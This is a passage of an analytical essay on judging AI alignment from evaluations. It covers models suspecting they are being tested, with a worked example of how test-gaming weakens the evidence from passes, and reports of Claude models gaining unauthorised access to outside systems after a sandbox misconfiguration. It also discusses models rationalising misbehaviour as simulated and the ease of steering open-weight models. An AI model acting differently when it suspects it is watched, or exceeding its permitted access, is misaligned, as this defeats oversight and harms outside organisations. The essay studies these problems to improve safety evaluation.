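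Models now suspect very often that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This weakens good behaviour as evidence, because a model that always behaves well would be hard to tell apart from one that behaves well whenever it suspects a test but misbehaves half the time otherwise.

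- *If the second model never suspects a test*, it passes half of them. One pass therefore halves the odds that we are dealing with the second model.
- *If it suspects a test in 96% of cases*, it passes 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 98% of them. It then takes about 34 passes in a row to halve the odds.

Mythos 5.2 may be a much less extreme case, because a model can suspect a test without being convinced of it, and may behave the same way regardless, as Anthropic encourages its models to do. Finding out whether they do requires measuring how the suspicion affects their behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has published little or nothing about this for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did report that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, but this doesn't show that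 the choice would have been worse without that awareness.

### When nothing bad has happened

METR faced a similar problem when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on an internal version of that report.

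A system that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whether it wants to, wants the opposite or wants nothing. In that case, the absence of catastrophe doesn't change the relative odds of these possibilities, just as the robot's daily visits to its charger didn't. METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year, so reassurance based on limited capability may not last long.

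Smaller harms that a system *could* cause are more informative. Mythos 5 was able to attempt an attack on an outsider, so whether it did so in a given situation is some evidence of what guides it. The evidence would be stronger if the model could easily succeed, saw that success would help with its task, and had no reason to think anyone was checking.

### Judging danger without settling the goal

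Many practical decisions don't depend on which explanation is right. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A false belief from the prompt is a much better explanation here than it was for Mythos 5. But a working barrier between the test and the internet would have protected the organisations whatever the models believed or wanted.

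For similar reasons, Järviniemi and colleagues want testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated. That claim can be mistaken, or it can be a rationalisation.

A system can also be dangerous *because* it has no firm goals. Hoscilowicz notes that if a few words can steer an open-weight model away from harmful behaviour, a malicious user can steer it towards such behaviour just as easily. Anyone deciding whether to release such a model needs to know what it can do and how readily it follows instructions, but does not need to know whether it wants anything.

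The explanation matters more when someone wants to change how a model behaves or predict what it will do somewhere new. If the model misread its prompt, a clearer one may be enough. If it is determined to finish its task, it may also need training in when to give up. If it has a lasting want for power, it might follow the clearer prompt only as long as doing so served that want.
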